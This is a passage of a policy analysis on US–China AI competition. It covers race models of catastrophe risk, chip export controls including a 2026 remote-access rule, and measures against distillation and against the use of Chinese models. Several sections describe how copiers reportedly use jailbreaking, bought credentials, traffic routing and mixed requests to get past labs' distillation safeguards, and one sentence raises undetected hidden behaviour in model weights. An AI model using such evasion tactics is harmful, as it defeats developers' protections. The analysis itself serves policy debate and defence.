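|---|---|
| None | 6.0 |
| 25% | 6.9 |
| 50% | 8.3 |
| 80% | 12.1 |
| 90% | 15.4 |

Gan's full model, in which research also speeds up, assumes a catch-up time of 12 months and implies a share of 81 per cent. He derives that share, which nobody has measured, from the catch-up time, which is itself a judgement by the forecasters of the AI Futures Project. The share also covers everything the follower learns from the leader, including from published papers. Still, the table makes it hard to argue both that Chinese developers merely copy and that American labs can't risk slowing down, because the more the Chinese developers depend on copying, the longer the American labs could stop without losing the lead.

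Gan then adds the risk that AI causes a catastrophe. In his scenario, this risk is 80 per cent if both countries race and 29 per cent if the leader pauses for 12 months while continuing its safety research. The inputs are illustrative, so only the comparisons mean much. Halving the rate at which the follower learns from the leader lowers the risk with a pause from 29 per cent to 18 per cent. About four of those 11 percentage points come from the follower being slower, and the other seven depend on the leader using its extra time for a longer pause.

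A close follower can also make a safety rule increase the overall risk. One rule in the model slows the leader whenever its monthly risk reaches a ceiling. The risk from the leader's own AI falls from 75 to 65 per cent, but the combined risk rises from 80 to 97 per cent. This happens because the rule slows the leader late, when AI models are most dangerous, and lets an unrestrained follower catch up then. The combined risk is only 41 per cent if the leader instead devotes a quarter of its compute to safety and a twentieth to new capability throughout.

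These percentages are based on the assumption that the danger ends for both countries once either one reaches the final level of AI, for instance because it uses its AI to protect everyone. A joint two-year pause reduces the risk to 7 per cent under this assumption but leaves it at 79 per cent without it.

Anthropic argues that a large American lead offers the best prospects for talks with China on safety. Gan's results on agreements support this only in part. Each country must be able to detect a secret advance in time to respond. A follower six months behind but with as much compute as the leader would catch a paused leader in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, which is a reason to keep the rival weaker. But a rival that expects to do badly in a race gains less from cooperating. If the leader would win 55 per cent of the control in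 a race instead of half, both sides would support a pause for only 11 months instead of 19.

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, rejects the premise that speed brings security. He criticizes what he calls the Regulation Sacrifice, the policy of giving up safety rules to win the race. This policy makes sense only if a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, the rules slow labs down enough to matter, and the security gained by arriving first outweighs the dangers of haste.

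Abiri argues that a lead is unlikely to last because the gap closed quickly even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing capacity. The best American model's advantage over the best Chinese model on Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on users' votes, fell from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. These figures probably overstate the convergence, since Chinese models lagged by an average of seven months over the same years. But his argument depends only on leads lasting months rather than decades, and the evidence for that is good.

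He is less convincing on whether rules slow labs down. Clear rules can reduce uncertainty and attract investment, but much of the research he draws on concerns environmental regulation and offers little evidence on whether three months of safety tests would delay a frontier model by three months.

Abiri argues that when a country drops its safeguards to move faster, rivals acquire the same capabilities within months, but the country keeps the risks. He expects these to begin with hacking and disinformation, then extend to biological weapons and eventually to systems nobody can control. He accepts that a lead of a few months could in principle be worth having if it brought a decisive advantage, but he doubts it would in practice.

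Abiri and Anthropic both think an unrestrained race is dangerous. Anthropic wants to hold the follower back, chiefly by restricting its access to chips and stopping distillation, and thinks this could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. Abiri expects any such lead to erode. Even if Anthropic is right about the lead, its safety argument works only if the labs would use the extra time to be careful.

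### What the labs would do with twelve months

A lab can delay a release without losing customers only for as long as it leads its nearest rival, whatever that rival's nationality. Setting Chinese developers back therefore doesn't give an American lab more time if its nearest rival is also American. Suppose Chinese developers fell from seven months behind to 12 just as an American lab finished a model that worried its safety staff. The lab could spend five more months on tests without a Chinese developer catching up, but if another American lab were two months behind, the first would start losing customers after two months.

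The American labs have already had a long lead, and they evidently didn't use it to slow down. The lead was longest in May 2024, at 14 months by Epoch AI's measure, and Epoch AI dates the acceleration of the American frontier to the month before. This is weak evidence about the future, because the models of 2024 gave the labs much less reason to slow down.

Even in the scenario that Anthropic hopes for, American labs use their lead largely to keep moving fast. In that scenario, American models in 2028 are 12 to 24 months ahead, the lead is growing, and the labs are still releasing models with large new abilities. If the labs were using their lead to be more cautious, it would be shrinking. Anthropic says the lead would give democracies "breathing room" to set rules, but those rules would have to slow the American labs themselves.

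Anthropic showed some restraint in April 2026 by giving Mythos Preview only to selected partners, which was easier while no Chinese developer had anything similar to sell. Limiting a model's release gives defenders time to fix flaws, but it doesn't give researchers more time to understand the model before its developer builds the next one.

Amodei has proposed coordinating the pace of AI development across the industry. If the American labs held one another to a common pace, their nearest rival still free to race would be Chinese, and a 12-month lead would leave more room for caution than a seven-month lead. Without such an arrangement, the labs would probably use most of the extra five months for speed rather than caution.

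## Limiting China's access to chips

The United States tries to hold Chinese developers back mainly by restricting the chips they can buy or rent. It does this through export controls, which forbid the sale of listed goods abroad or require a licence for it. Chip controls do not limit what a follower can learn from the leader, but they could lengthen the follower's lag even if nobody stopped the copying.

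### How a shortage of chips lengthens the lag

An AI developer needs chips to train new models, run the experiments that show what to train, and serve customers. A chip can do only one of these jobs at a time. A developer with a popular model and too few chips must either take chips away from research or turn customers away and lose revenue that could have paid for the next model.

With fewer chips for training, a follower has to aim at matching an older model. The earlier calculation of what a follower saves by arriving late gives a rough idea of how much older. Suppose that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of *g* each year, that the leaders' training compute grows fivefold a year, and that a control leaves the follower with a share *r* of the compute it would otherwise have had. The lag then grows by this many months:

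12 × ln(1/r) / ln(5g)

| Share of compute left | Added lag if the compute needed falls 3-fold a year | Added lag if it falls 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.0 months | 0.7 months |
| 60% | 2.3 months | 1.6 months |
| 50% | 3.1 months | 2.1 months |
| 25% | 6.1 months | 4.3 months |

A follower that loses half its chips falls back only two or three months, because matching a model two or three months older takes half as much compute. Stopping the follower from adding any chips would do far more, because its compute would stay the same while the leaders' grew fivefold a year. Its lag would then grow by about five to seven months every year. A control can seem to fail at first because the follower's existing chips keep working.

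The formula assumes that the follower's research continues at the same speed. With fewer chips for experiments, that research would probably slow down, which would make the effect larger. More distillation would make the effect smaller, because distillation saves compute.

### From the first controls to the H200

On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first broad controls, which required licences to sell China advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. Nvidia responded with chips that fell just within the limits, including the H800, which DeepSeek used for V3 and R1. BIS tightened the limits on 17 October 2023 to close such loopholes, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips* (2023). BIS said both sets of rules were meant to restrict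 China's ability to buy and make chips "critical for military advantage".

In January 2025, the departing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system. The Trump administration announced in May that it wouldn't enforce the rule. In April, it had begun requiring a licence for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to meet the 2023 limits. That requirement cost Nvidia billions of dollars in unsold stock. In July, the administration reversed itself and agreed to grant licences.

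Early in 2026 the administration went further and approved sales of the H200, which is more powerful than the H20 but not among Nvidia's best chips. One condition was that American buyers had enough supply. But in August Nvidia disclosed that the Chinese government had itself restricted sales of some H200 products to customers in China (*Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US*, The Korea Times, 2026).

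The US still barred sales of Blackwell, Nvidia's newer generation of chips, to Chinese buyers. But the controls applied to shipments, so a Chinese company could rent Blackwell-class chips in a Southeast Asian data centre (The Tech Portal, *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in*, 2026).

### The rule on data centres in third countries

BIS released a rule against such rentals on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. BIS (2026) said that the rule brought the controls on remote access into line with those on physical shipments, and that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it.

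The rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives Chinese-headquartered companies, or their foreign subsidiaries, more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports an estimate that the limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. That is a tiny fraction of the computing power a frontier lab has, but going by DeepSeek's reported chip-hours, 750 chips of similar speed could have trained V3 in about five months. Renting small blocks at several sites won't necessarily get round the limit, because the rule adds together the computing power of data centres that are networked to work as one.

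A second requirement covers Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, which BIS considers likely diversion points. Anyone sending advanced chips there now needs a licence, unless the recipient is a US-headquartered company and the exporter files reports. The law firm Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved entities.

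Enforcement relies heavily on exporters, who must find out who owns or controls a data centre's customers. If the data centre won't provide enough information, BIS will presume that the exporter knew of a forbidden use. The rule also covers non-Chinese customers that train models on behalf of Chinese companies. It exempts systems that only recommend products or content, so a Chinese online shop can still rent chips abroad for its recommendation system.

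Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that BIS is taking comments until 19 January, and that both the limit and the method of adding up sites are likely to draw objections. The same rule formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, including its controls on exporting certain model weights.

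The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) reports that the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that by the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced compute would come from renting data centres abroad and another 7 per cent from smuggling. If the United States stopped both completely and nothing replaced them, China would have about 60 per cent of the compute it would otherwise have had. By the formula above, that would add roughly two months to the lag. A developer that rents more than the average would fall further behind, while imperfect enforcement would reduce the effect for everyone.

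### Beijing's response

China's Ministry of Commerce accused Washington on 17 November of abusing export controls and threatened countermeasures if it continued, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen two days later, the day the rule took effect. NDTV reported that Trump seemed keen to distinguish the most sophisticated chips, which China should not have, from less advanced ones that American companies could keep selling.

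Beijing could easily have retaliated by letting a suspended export ban take effect again. In December 2024 it had answered an earlier round of chip controls by banning exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in chips and weapons. It later suspended the ban as part of a trade truce, and the suspension was about to expire. On 24 November the ministry extended the suspension to 27 January 2027 (VOA, *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals*, 2026). Exports for American military use are still prohibited.

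By late November Beijing had protested but not retaliated. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the ministry, told The Straits Times that China was being patient while Washington decided what it wanted, and that it had "many options". The wider truce expires on 10 January. China produces 99 per cent of the world's primary low-purity gallium, so a renewed export ban could hurt American chipmakers and the American armed forces, a risk that any assessment of the rule should include.

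### Evidence that the controls bind

Chinese developers have said they are short of chips. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told an interviewer in 2024 that bans on shipments of advanced chips were the company's problem and that money had never been a problem. He had some reason to exaggerate, since such complaints may encourage the US government to relax its rules, but they could equally encourage it to keep the rules by suggesting that they work.

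Reuters reported on 12 November that Chinese AI companies were trying to secure capacity in overseas data centres before the new rule arrived. They would have had little reason to hurry if domestic chips had been as good and plentiful as those available overseas.

Moonshot's suspension of new subscriptions after Kimi K3's launch shows that a chip shortage affected its sales, but not how much of the shortage export controls caused, because a successful launch can overwhelm a start-up in any country. The shortage limited Moonshot's income more than it limited use of K3, since an American cloud company could serve the published weights on chips that Moonshot isn't allowed to buy.

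The roughly tenfold American advantage in compute is weaker evidence of the controls' effect, because the leading American labs' advantage in AI revenue is nearly as large. They might have much of their compute advantage even without the controls, because they have more money to spend. This explanation is less convincing for Alibaba and ByteDance, which have large, profitable businesses outside AI. Chinese labs' lower AI revenue may also be partly a result of having too few chips to serve customers.

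Chinese developers' lag peaked in May 2024, well after the second round of controls, and then fell. The controls of 2022 and 2023 therefore did not cause a lasting increase in the lag, but it might have fallen more without them. Overall, there is fairly good evidence that the controls make compute scarcer and more expensive for Chinese developers, but poor evidence of how many months this has set them back.

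### Evidence that they spur adaptation

Critics of the controls say that scarcity has pushed China towards efficient methods, its own chips and open release. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, looked for signs of this on GitHub. They counted how often developers forked projects (copied them into their own accounts to use or change) in the weeks around four American decisions: the August 2022 law that subsidised American chipmaking, and the export controls of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024.

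Projects related to language models gained an average of 0.143 forks a week from Chinese developers and 0.012 from American ones. The difference was largest around the decisions that restricted access to compute. Jin and colleagues used unrelated projects as a comparison group, which helps rule out a general rise in Chinese activity on the site.

The paper's method of separating the two countries is crude. It had no location data, so it counted every fork made up to hour 17 of the day as Chinese and every later one as American. If the hours are in Universal Time, as in GitHub's public records, the "Chinese" group includes Europe's entire working day and New York's morning. That group also covers three quarters of the day, so it could show a larger absolute rise even if activity everywhere grew by the same percentage. In addition, DeepSeek released V3 less than four weeks after the December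 2024 controls, and that release alone could have drawn developers to open models.

The study also found that the number of Chinese papers on saving compute rose sharply after October 2022 relative to the number of American ones. But this comparison used the number of papers rather than their share of each country's research. Chinese AI research was growing quickly anyway, so the number of papers on efficiency could have risen without any shift in priorities.

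This design can show that activity around open models rose at about the time Washington acted, but not that the controls caused the rise. Jin and colleagues claim only an association, and they point out that Chinese policy favoured open source before the controls began. Most importantly for the lag, they didn't measure whether Chinese models became more capable as a result, and forks are weak evidence of that because making one takes a single click and may lead to nothing.

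Chinese developers have probably adapted to the restrictions. DeepSeek got good results from H800s, and MiniMax has built a model for Chinese chips. But adapting does not necessarily make up for the lost chips. A developer that loses half its chips and uses the rest 20 per cent more efficiently has the equivalent of 60 per cent of its original compute. By the formula, its lag grows by about two months, compared with about three without the efficiency gain. To keep its lag from growing, it would have to double its efficiency, on top of the gains it would have made anyway, and keep the leading labs from adopting the same methods.

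### The dispute over selling older chips

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued for selling chips to China in an interview with House committees on 1 December 2026. He had resigned on 12 November after acknowledging a relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for allegedly diverting chips to China, which it denies. Nvidia's board reinstated him on 23 November at Trump's urging, according to WFTV's *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House China committee, said after the interview that Huang's credibility on national security had "taken a serious hit", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang wraps marathon 12-hour interview, but leaves lawmakers frustrated* (2026). Huang's credibility affects how far lawmakers should rely on his word, but they can judge his argument separately.

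Huang accepts that some sales should remain illegal, but he argues that a complete ban would hand China's market to Chinese chipmakers, who would use the income to improve and then compete with Nvidia abroad. He also argues that sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote in January that the United States shouldn't sell chips to China because that would boost Chinese industry.

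Both could be right about different years. Suppose that Chinese factories make 20 units of AI computing power a year and American companies sell China another 100. If sales continue, Chinese output grows by 25 per cent a year. If the United States bans them, Chinese chipmakers gain guaranteed customers and their output doubles every year. In the first year, the ban cuts China's new supply from 120 units to 20. By the fourth year, China gets 160 units under the ban and would have got 139 without it. If output under the ban instead grows by 50 per cent a year, the ban keeps China's annual supply lower until the seventh year. These numbers are invented, but they show that the dispute depends on how much a ban speeds up Chinese production and how much the next few years matter compared with later ones.

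Controls on chipmaking equipment can delay the crossover. Secretary of State Marco Rubio told senators in June that these controls were crucial to keeping the American edge. A government could sell China older chips and still deny it the machines to make its own without contradicting itself. That combination is the policy most likely to produce the dependence that Huang describes.

Beijing's restrictions on the H200 weaken Huang's argument, though. Beijing limits purchases of American chips even when Washington permits them, evidently to avoid dependence, and this already reserves some of the market for Chinese chipmakers. An American ban would therefore add less to those chipmakers' growth than he suggests. It would also deprive Chinese developers of fewer chips than if Beijing let them buy freely.

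Huang's supporters also argue that sales to China pay for American research. In 2025 he put the Chinese AI market at $50 billion. Even if Nvidia won all of it, that would be about 15 per cent of its sales at its early 2026 rate. This is a large sum, but Nvidia's research doesn't depend on it. The loss would be smaller still if Nvidia can sell every chip it makes, because other customers would buy the chips that don't go to China. The Korea Times reports that Nvidia appeared to reconsider its H200 sales in November, while Huang was out of office.

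### Whom the controls protect

Chip controls reduce Nvidia's sales but help some of its largest customers, the leading labs, by weakening their Chinese competitors. When chips are scarce, the controls may also make it easier for the labs to buy them. Nvidia lobbied against the November rule, while Anthropic has asked for tighter controls. Both positions match the companies' commercial interests, so neither is good evidence about the national interest.

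American cloud companies also benefit from the rule. A Malaysian data-centre operator now needs a licence for chips that an American company can bring into Malaysia by only filing a report. This part of the rule most resembles ordinary support for national industry, although American operators abroad also lose large Chinese customers. The rule also harms some companies with no stake in US-China competition. Holland & Knight warns that Israeli chip designers can't qualify as "authorized" under the new manufacturing rules, and will face immediate disruption unless they already have BIS's approval.

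Officials describe the controls as a security measure. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), Moolenaar also said that the November rule would help "protect America's lead in the AI race". The rule is better designed to protect that lead than to keep AI from the Chinese military. Some of the military's known projects use versions of DeepSeek and Qwen that would run on a handful of chips, far below the limit of 750. The companies that need more than 750 are mostly those training and serving the largest commercial models. The rule's security benefit therefore depends almost entirely on how much a longer American lead is worth, and on the forecast above, the rule would lengthen that lead by about two months.

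## Acting against copying and against the use of Chinese models

Chip controls slow every large Chinese developer, including any that never copied anything. Measures against copying are narrower. They aim to protect American labs from developers who obtain their models' answers by deceit. Measures against use aim to keep American companies and agencies from relying on Chinese models, because of the risk to their data, systems and supply. Evidence for measures against copying is seldom evidence for measures against use, or the reverse. If Alibaba trained Qwen on millions of Claude's answers, Anthropic has a grievance, but the copying doesn't make Qwen any less safe for the customers of Airbnb, which uses it.

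### The April memorandum and the September advisory

On 23 April 2026 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) sent the heads of federal departments and agencies a memorandum, NSTM-4, according to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*. OSTP director Michael Kratsios wrote in it that foreign entities, mostly in China, were using proxy accounts and jailbreaking to distil American models on an industrial scale. He named no companies, Defense One (2026) noted.

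According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the memorandum commits agencies to telling American AI companies who is trying to distil their models and how, helping the companies coordinate, and working with them on best practices. Agencies will also "explore a range of measures" to hold foreign actors accountable. NSTM-4 sets no standard of proof because it imposes no penalty. A Chinese critique, Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026), acknowledges that the memorandum accepts legitimate distillation, but objects that it describes learning from a model's answers as copying the model.

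Agencies have since acted on some of this. The day after the memorandum, the State Department reportedly told American diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent Beijing a formal message. On 8 September, three agencies, including the National Security Agency, issued a joint cybersecurity advisory that named those three companies and also Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai. The advisory recommended defences to American firms but did not require them. This account comes from *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, which says that the agencies gave no evidence. Researchers had also complained of a lack of evidence for the accusation against Kimi K3. Agencies may have good reasons to keep their sources secret, but foreign governments then have to take the accusation on trust.

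### The bill on model theft

Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, H.R. 8283, on 15 April. A week later the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version 43 to 0, according to *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, a page on the legislation tracker The Lobby. The page lists 21 cosponsors, two of them Democrats.

As introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) defines a "model extraction attack" as the unauthorised extraction of a closed American model's capabilities to train or improve another model. The attacker must also have bypassed access controls, used false or unauthorised credentials, or broken terms of use that specifically forbid such training.

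Officials could infer the purpose of the queries from circumstantial evidence such as their volume and timing, their concentration on particular skills, the use of coordinated accounts, and a match with another model's development schedule. They would not have to find the distilled data in the finished model, which outsiders could rarely do. But a company could innocently produce a similar pattern by running a large set of tests through several accounts.

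Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, the State Department and other agencies would have to determine which foreign companies had carried out such attacks and which had sold the attackers access. The Commerce Department would report the findings to Congress a month later, and the State Department would publish a list of attackers. A committee of agencies would also vote on whether to add offenders to the Entity List, Commerce's register of foreign companies that Americans need a licence to supply with controlled goods. In the text as introduced, that vote covers only attacks made after the first assessment, so a developer that stopped before then would not face it. The president would be allowed, but not required, to freeze the American property of any company identified, including for earlier attacks.

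Just Security supports leaving the sanctions optional so that the president can use them in bargaining. It also values the assessment, since the public record does not show how much any Chinese developer depends on distillation. The assessment may be the most useful part of the bill, because most of what the public knows about the copying comes from labs that compete with the accused, and a government finding with published reasons would be harder to dismiss. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, says the bill closes a loophole that lets China get around chip controls by distilling American models, though the bill does not itself cut off anyone's access to a model.

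The House had not passed the bill by early December, and it will lapse when this Congress ends in January. Its supporters had hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill. On 4 December, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Eastland) reported that congressional leaders had cleared three measures for that package, all about chips or chipmaking equipment. Unless the final text also includes the model-theft bill, its supporters will have to reintroduce it in a Congress that Democrats control. Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The bill could well survive the change in control, since no Democrat on the committee opposed it, but it would compete for time with the investigations of Nvidia and chip exports that Democrats have promised.

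### Sanctions and the proof they need

The administration doesn't need the bill to impose sanctions. When Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened them on 21 July, he said the government was finding "watermarks" of American models in many Chinese ones, according to Fedasiuk. A watermark is a pattern that lets a developer recognise its model's output. Finding one would suggest that a Chinese model had been trained on an American model's output but, as with K3 calling itself Claude, would not show whether the developer had collected that output through false accounts or found it on the open web.

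*AI Distillation Attacks*, a memo from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes two existing powers, and CNAS recommends a third.

| Power | What officials must show | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Reasonable cause to believe, from specific facts, that a company is acting against US security or foreign policy | Suppliers need a licence, which Commerce would normally refuse |
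| Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 | The company knowingly took part in, or benefited from, a significant theft of trade secrets that threatens US security or economic stability | The president must impose at least five of 12 listed sanctions |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) | The president has declared an emergency, and the company's conduct falls under the resulting order | A ban on services to the company, or a freeze on its property and transactions |

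The Entity List requires the least proof, but it fits the offence poorly. CNAS points out that the Commerce Department doesn't treat API answers as a controlled item, so an American company might still be free to answer a listed company's requests. The 2022 act depends on treating a model's capabilities as a trade secret, which IAPS admits would be a novel interpretation. The government first used that act in February 2026. An order under IEEPA could ban the service directly. CNAS suggests starting with the resellers and a ban on AI services to the Chinese developers, then imposing full sanctions on the developers only if they don't stop copying.

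Sanctions deter only if the developer has more to lose than it gains. If copying is worth *G* to a developer and sanctions would cost it *S*, it has a financial reason to stop once the probability of sanctions exceeds

G / S

Suppose, for illustration, that copying is worth $50 million to a developer and sanctions would cost it $400 million. A 12.5 per cent chance of sanctions would then be enough to deter copying. But if the developer has already lost most of what sanctions would take away, and they would cost it only another $100 million, the chance has to be 50 per cent. The November rule on overseas data centres restricts Chinese developers' access to chips whether or not they copy, so the threat of being added to the Entity List is a weaker deterrent. Sanctions under IEEPA could still cut off a developer's American customers and payments.

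Reuters reported on 18 November, in a story carried by the Hindustan Times, that officials had stopped short of punitive action against Chinese AI companies. This seems to refer to the developers accused of distillation, since Washington had sanctioned five other Chinese companies in October over Google's trade secrets. On 23 November, according to Lau and colleagues, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed, which was under investigation over chip smuggling, and six other companies in South-East Asia to the Entity List. Washington appears not to have sanctioned any company for distillation by early December.

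Diplomacy may be part of the reason. When the memorandum came out in April, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested that Trump might not want to upset Xi Jinping before a planned visit to Beijing (O'Brien, *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models*). The two leaders met again in November, and their trade truce expires in January, so the administration keeps having the same reason to delay.

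### Punishing fraud or the technique

Fedasiuk wants Washington to punish industrial-scale fraud but not distillation itself. He argues that a ban on distillation would be unenforceable because any legitimate customer can save a model's answers and turn them into training data. Even if a ban worked, he says, it would protect two or three frontier labs and harm every other developer. He thinks existing law is enough to punish the fraud.

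This is a sensible place to draw the line because the conduct is wrong whoever does it. An American who opened thousands of accounts with stolen payment cards would also be breaking the law. US prosecutors could charge that person but can rarely bring a company in Beijing to court, so sanctions serve a purpose that ordinary law can't.

As introduced, the model-theft bill goes further than Fedasiuk's line. It covers a breach of terms without any deceit, and it applies to any foreign company that carries out an extraction attack. Suppose a Canadian start-up opens a Claude account in its own name, pays its bills, and trains a competing model on the answers without Anthropic's permission. The State Department could put it on the public list and the president could freeze its American assets. An American start-up that did the same would risk only its account and perhaps a lawsuit. The government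 would probably leave the Canadian company alone, but limiting the definition to false identities and evaded controls would remove the risk.

The bill does not cover American academics, but a general ban on distillation would harm them. Toner told senators that outside researchers commonly distil the big companies' models, and that most people in the field accept this if the researchers aren't building a commercial competitor. She also warned that many ways of restricting distillation would flag legitimate customers by mistake.

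The size of that problem depends on how rare the copying is. Suppose a lab has 10 million accounts, and 24,000 of them, the number Anthropic reported in February, belong to copiers. A detector that catches 90 per cent of the copiers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else would flag 21,600 copiers and 99,760 innocent customers, so more than four out of five flagged accounts would be innocent. If the detector wrongly flagged only one innocent customer in 1,000, nearly a third of the flagged accounts would still be innocent. The total number of accounts and the error rates are invented. In practice a lab can check identity documents or several signals before closing an account, but a small company or a student may find those checks harder to pass than a professional reseller does.

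### What the labs can do for themselves

A lab can look for signs of copying in what customers ask, who they claim to be, where their traffic comes from, and how their accounts behave over time. CNAS describes how Chinese resellers, known as transfer stations, disguise most of these signals. They buy credentials, route traffic through many servers, and mix requests for training data with ordinary ones for coding or translation. One of them, CloseAI, lists the cost of banned accounts among its normal expenses. The resellers can't hide the prompts from the company running the model, but that company isn't always the lab. When a customer uses Claude through Amazon's cloud, the request goes to Amazon, which promises customers that it won't share their prompts or the answers with the model's developer.

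A developer that spreads its requests across several labs and clouds may therefore look harmless to each of them. Labs could address this by sharing information, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have begun doing so through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. But they share little because they aren't sure what antitrust law allows, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Just Security. Competitors that exchange information about customers and then refuse to serve some of them can look like a cartel. In Just Security's view, a narrow exchange of security information would probably be lawful, but company lawyers would have to examine each case, which is slow when copiers can change accounts in hours.

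The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could remove most of this doubt with a joint statement. They issued one in 2014 on sharing information about cyber attacks, and Congress wrote a similar protection into law the next year. CNAS wants the statement to address the Stored Communications Act as well, which limits what providers may disclose about their customers. It suggests that labs share hashes, short codes computed from prompts. Two labs that received the same prompt would get the same code and could spot a campaign without showing each other any customer's text. An ordinary hash changes completely if one word of the prompt changes, so the labs would need a kind that can also be used to match similar prompts.

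Such guidance would cost little and would not punish anyone by mistake. It should still be narrow, because the same companies would benefit from a shared blacklist that also kept out legitimate competitors.

There is some evidence that the labs' defences already work. Reuters reported on 26 November, citing unnamed sources, that Z.ai had missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, a model of about 3 trillion parameters, partly because safeguards against distillation had become more effective (The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*). Z.ai had still hoped to release the model by the end of the year, which suggests a delay of about a month, only part of it due to the safeguards. The new chip rule could push the release into 2027. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan predicts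 that defences against distillation will generally have the earlier effect, because they disrupt the post-training of intermediate releases, while limits on computing power will have a major effect on the pretraining of flagship models.

Nobody has run an experiment to measure what distillation contributes, and the closest substitute so far is a delay after developers lose access. If the sources are right, the delay is evidence that distillation saves Z.ai time. But Z.ai released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, that same week, which is evidence that it can do without some distillation.

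One of Reuters' sources said that safeguards had also slowed Moonshot, and that the company had begun distilling Google's and Meta's models instead as Anthropic's and OpenAI's became harder to use. Moonshot has denied that K3's gains came from distillation. If the source is right, one lab's defences partly move the problem to another lab, which strengthens the case for sharing information. Meta also publishes the weights of its Muse Glimmer model. A developer could distil that model without false accounts, and no lab could detect it.

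### Removing Chinese models from government systems

Any measure against Chinese models should also cover equally risky American models, unless its supporters can give a reason specific to China, such as the Communist Party's power over Chinese companies.

The Department of Homeland Security told federal civilian agencies in October 2026 to remove DeepSeek products from their computer systems, according to Global Times. The original version of the No Adversarial AI Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in June 2025, would go further. It would require a federal council to list AI models from China and other adversary countries, and would bar agencies from buying or using them, with exceptions for purposes such as research and testing.

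Beijing could compel DeepSeek, but not an American developer, to hand over users' data, which is a China-specific reason to restrict the use of DeepSeek's own app and API. That reason is weaker when an agency runs published weights on its own computers. The main risk is then hijacking, and an American model that was as easy to hijack would be equally unsuitable. Requiring every model to pass a security test would address that risk better than excluding models by country. However, testers might miss hidden behaviour, and a foreign government might have ordered it. That could justify excluding Chinese weights from the most sensitive work even if they passed every test.

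An order that names one company also leaves out other companies' models. Reuters reported in September, according to a November article in the Hindustan Times, that a US government website was using an Alibaba model to let people search proposed federal regulations. An order about DeepSeek doesn't affect that website. The regulations are public, though, so there is little secret information for the model to leak. A rule based on the task and on where the model runs would restrict that search tool less than a system that handles tax records.

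### Inquiries into companies and the disclosure plan

In April, two Republican committee chairmen, Andrew Garbarino of Homeland Security and John Moolenaar of the China committee, opened an inquiry into American companies' use of Chinese models. They wrote to Airbnb and to Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, and DoorDash also received a letter. The inquiry requires no finding of wrongdoing and imposes no penalty, but a company may well drop a Chinese model to avoid the attention.

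Customers don't always know which model they are using. Anysphere, the maker of Cursor, advertised its Composer 2 model without saying that it was built on Kimi K2.5. According to Fudan University, developers found out from the name "kimi-k2p5-rl" in the API's responses, and a co-founder then confirmed it. A company that gives Cursor access to its source code has a legitimate interest in knowing which model Composer 2 was built on. It would have the same interest if Anysphere had quietly used an American model with a poor security record, so this argument for disclosure passes the test only if the duty covers every model.

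The Treasury and OSTP have discussed a plan that would require companies such as Airbnb to say on their websites that they use Chinese models. People who described the plan to Reuters said it was meant to discourage use without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear in November whether the idea was gaining support. Moolenaar welcomed it, arguing that risks remain even when American companies run the models on their own infrastructure. Xiang Ligang, the telecoms analyst, told Global Times that companies might switch to costlier models under political pressure without improving their services.

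Both could be right, depending on what the notice includes. A label reading only "uses Chinese AI" would apply equally to Airbnb, which runs Qwen through American providers, and to a company that sends its customers' messages to servers in China. Customers would learn much more about their risk from a notice that listed the model, the company running it and the country where the data goes, and the same notice would work equally well for an American model.

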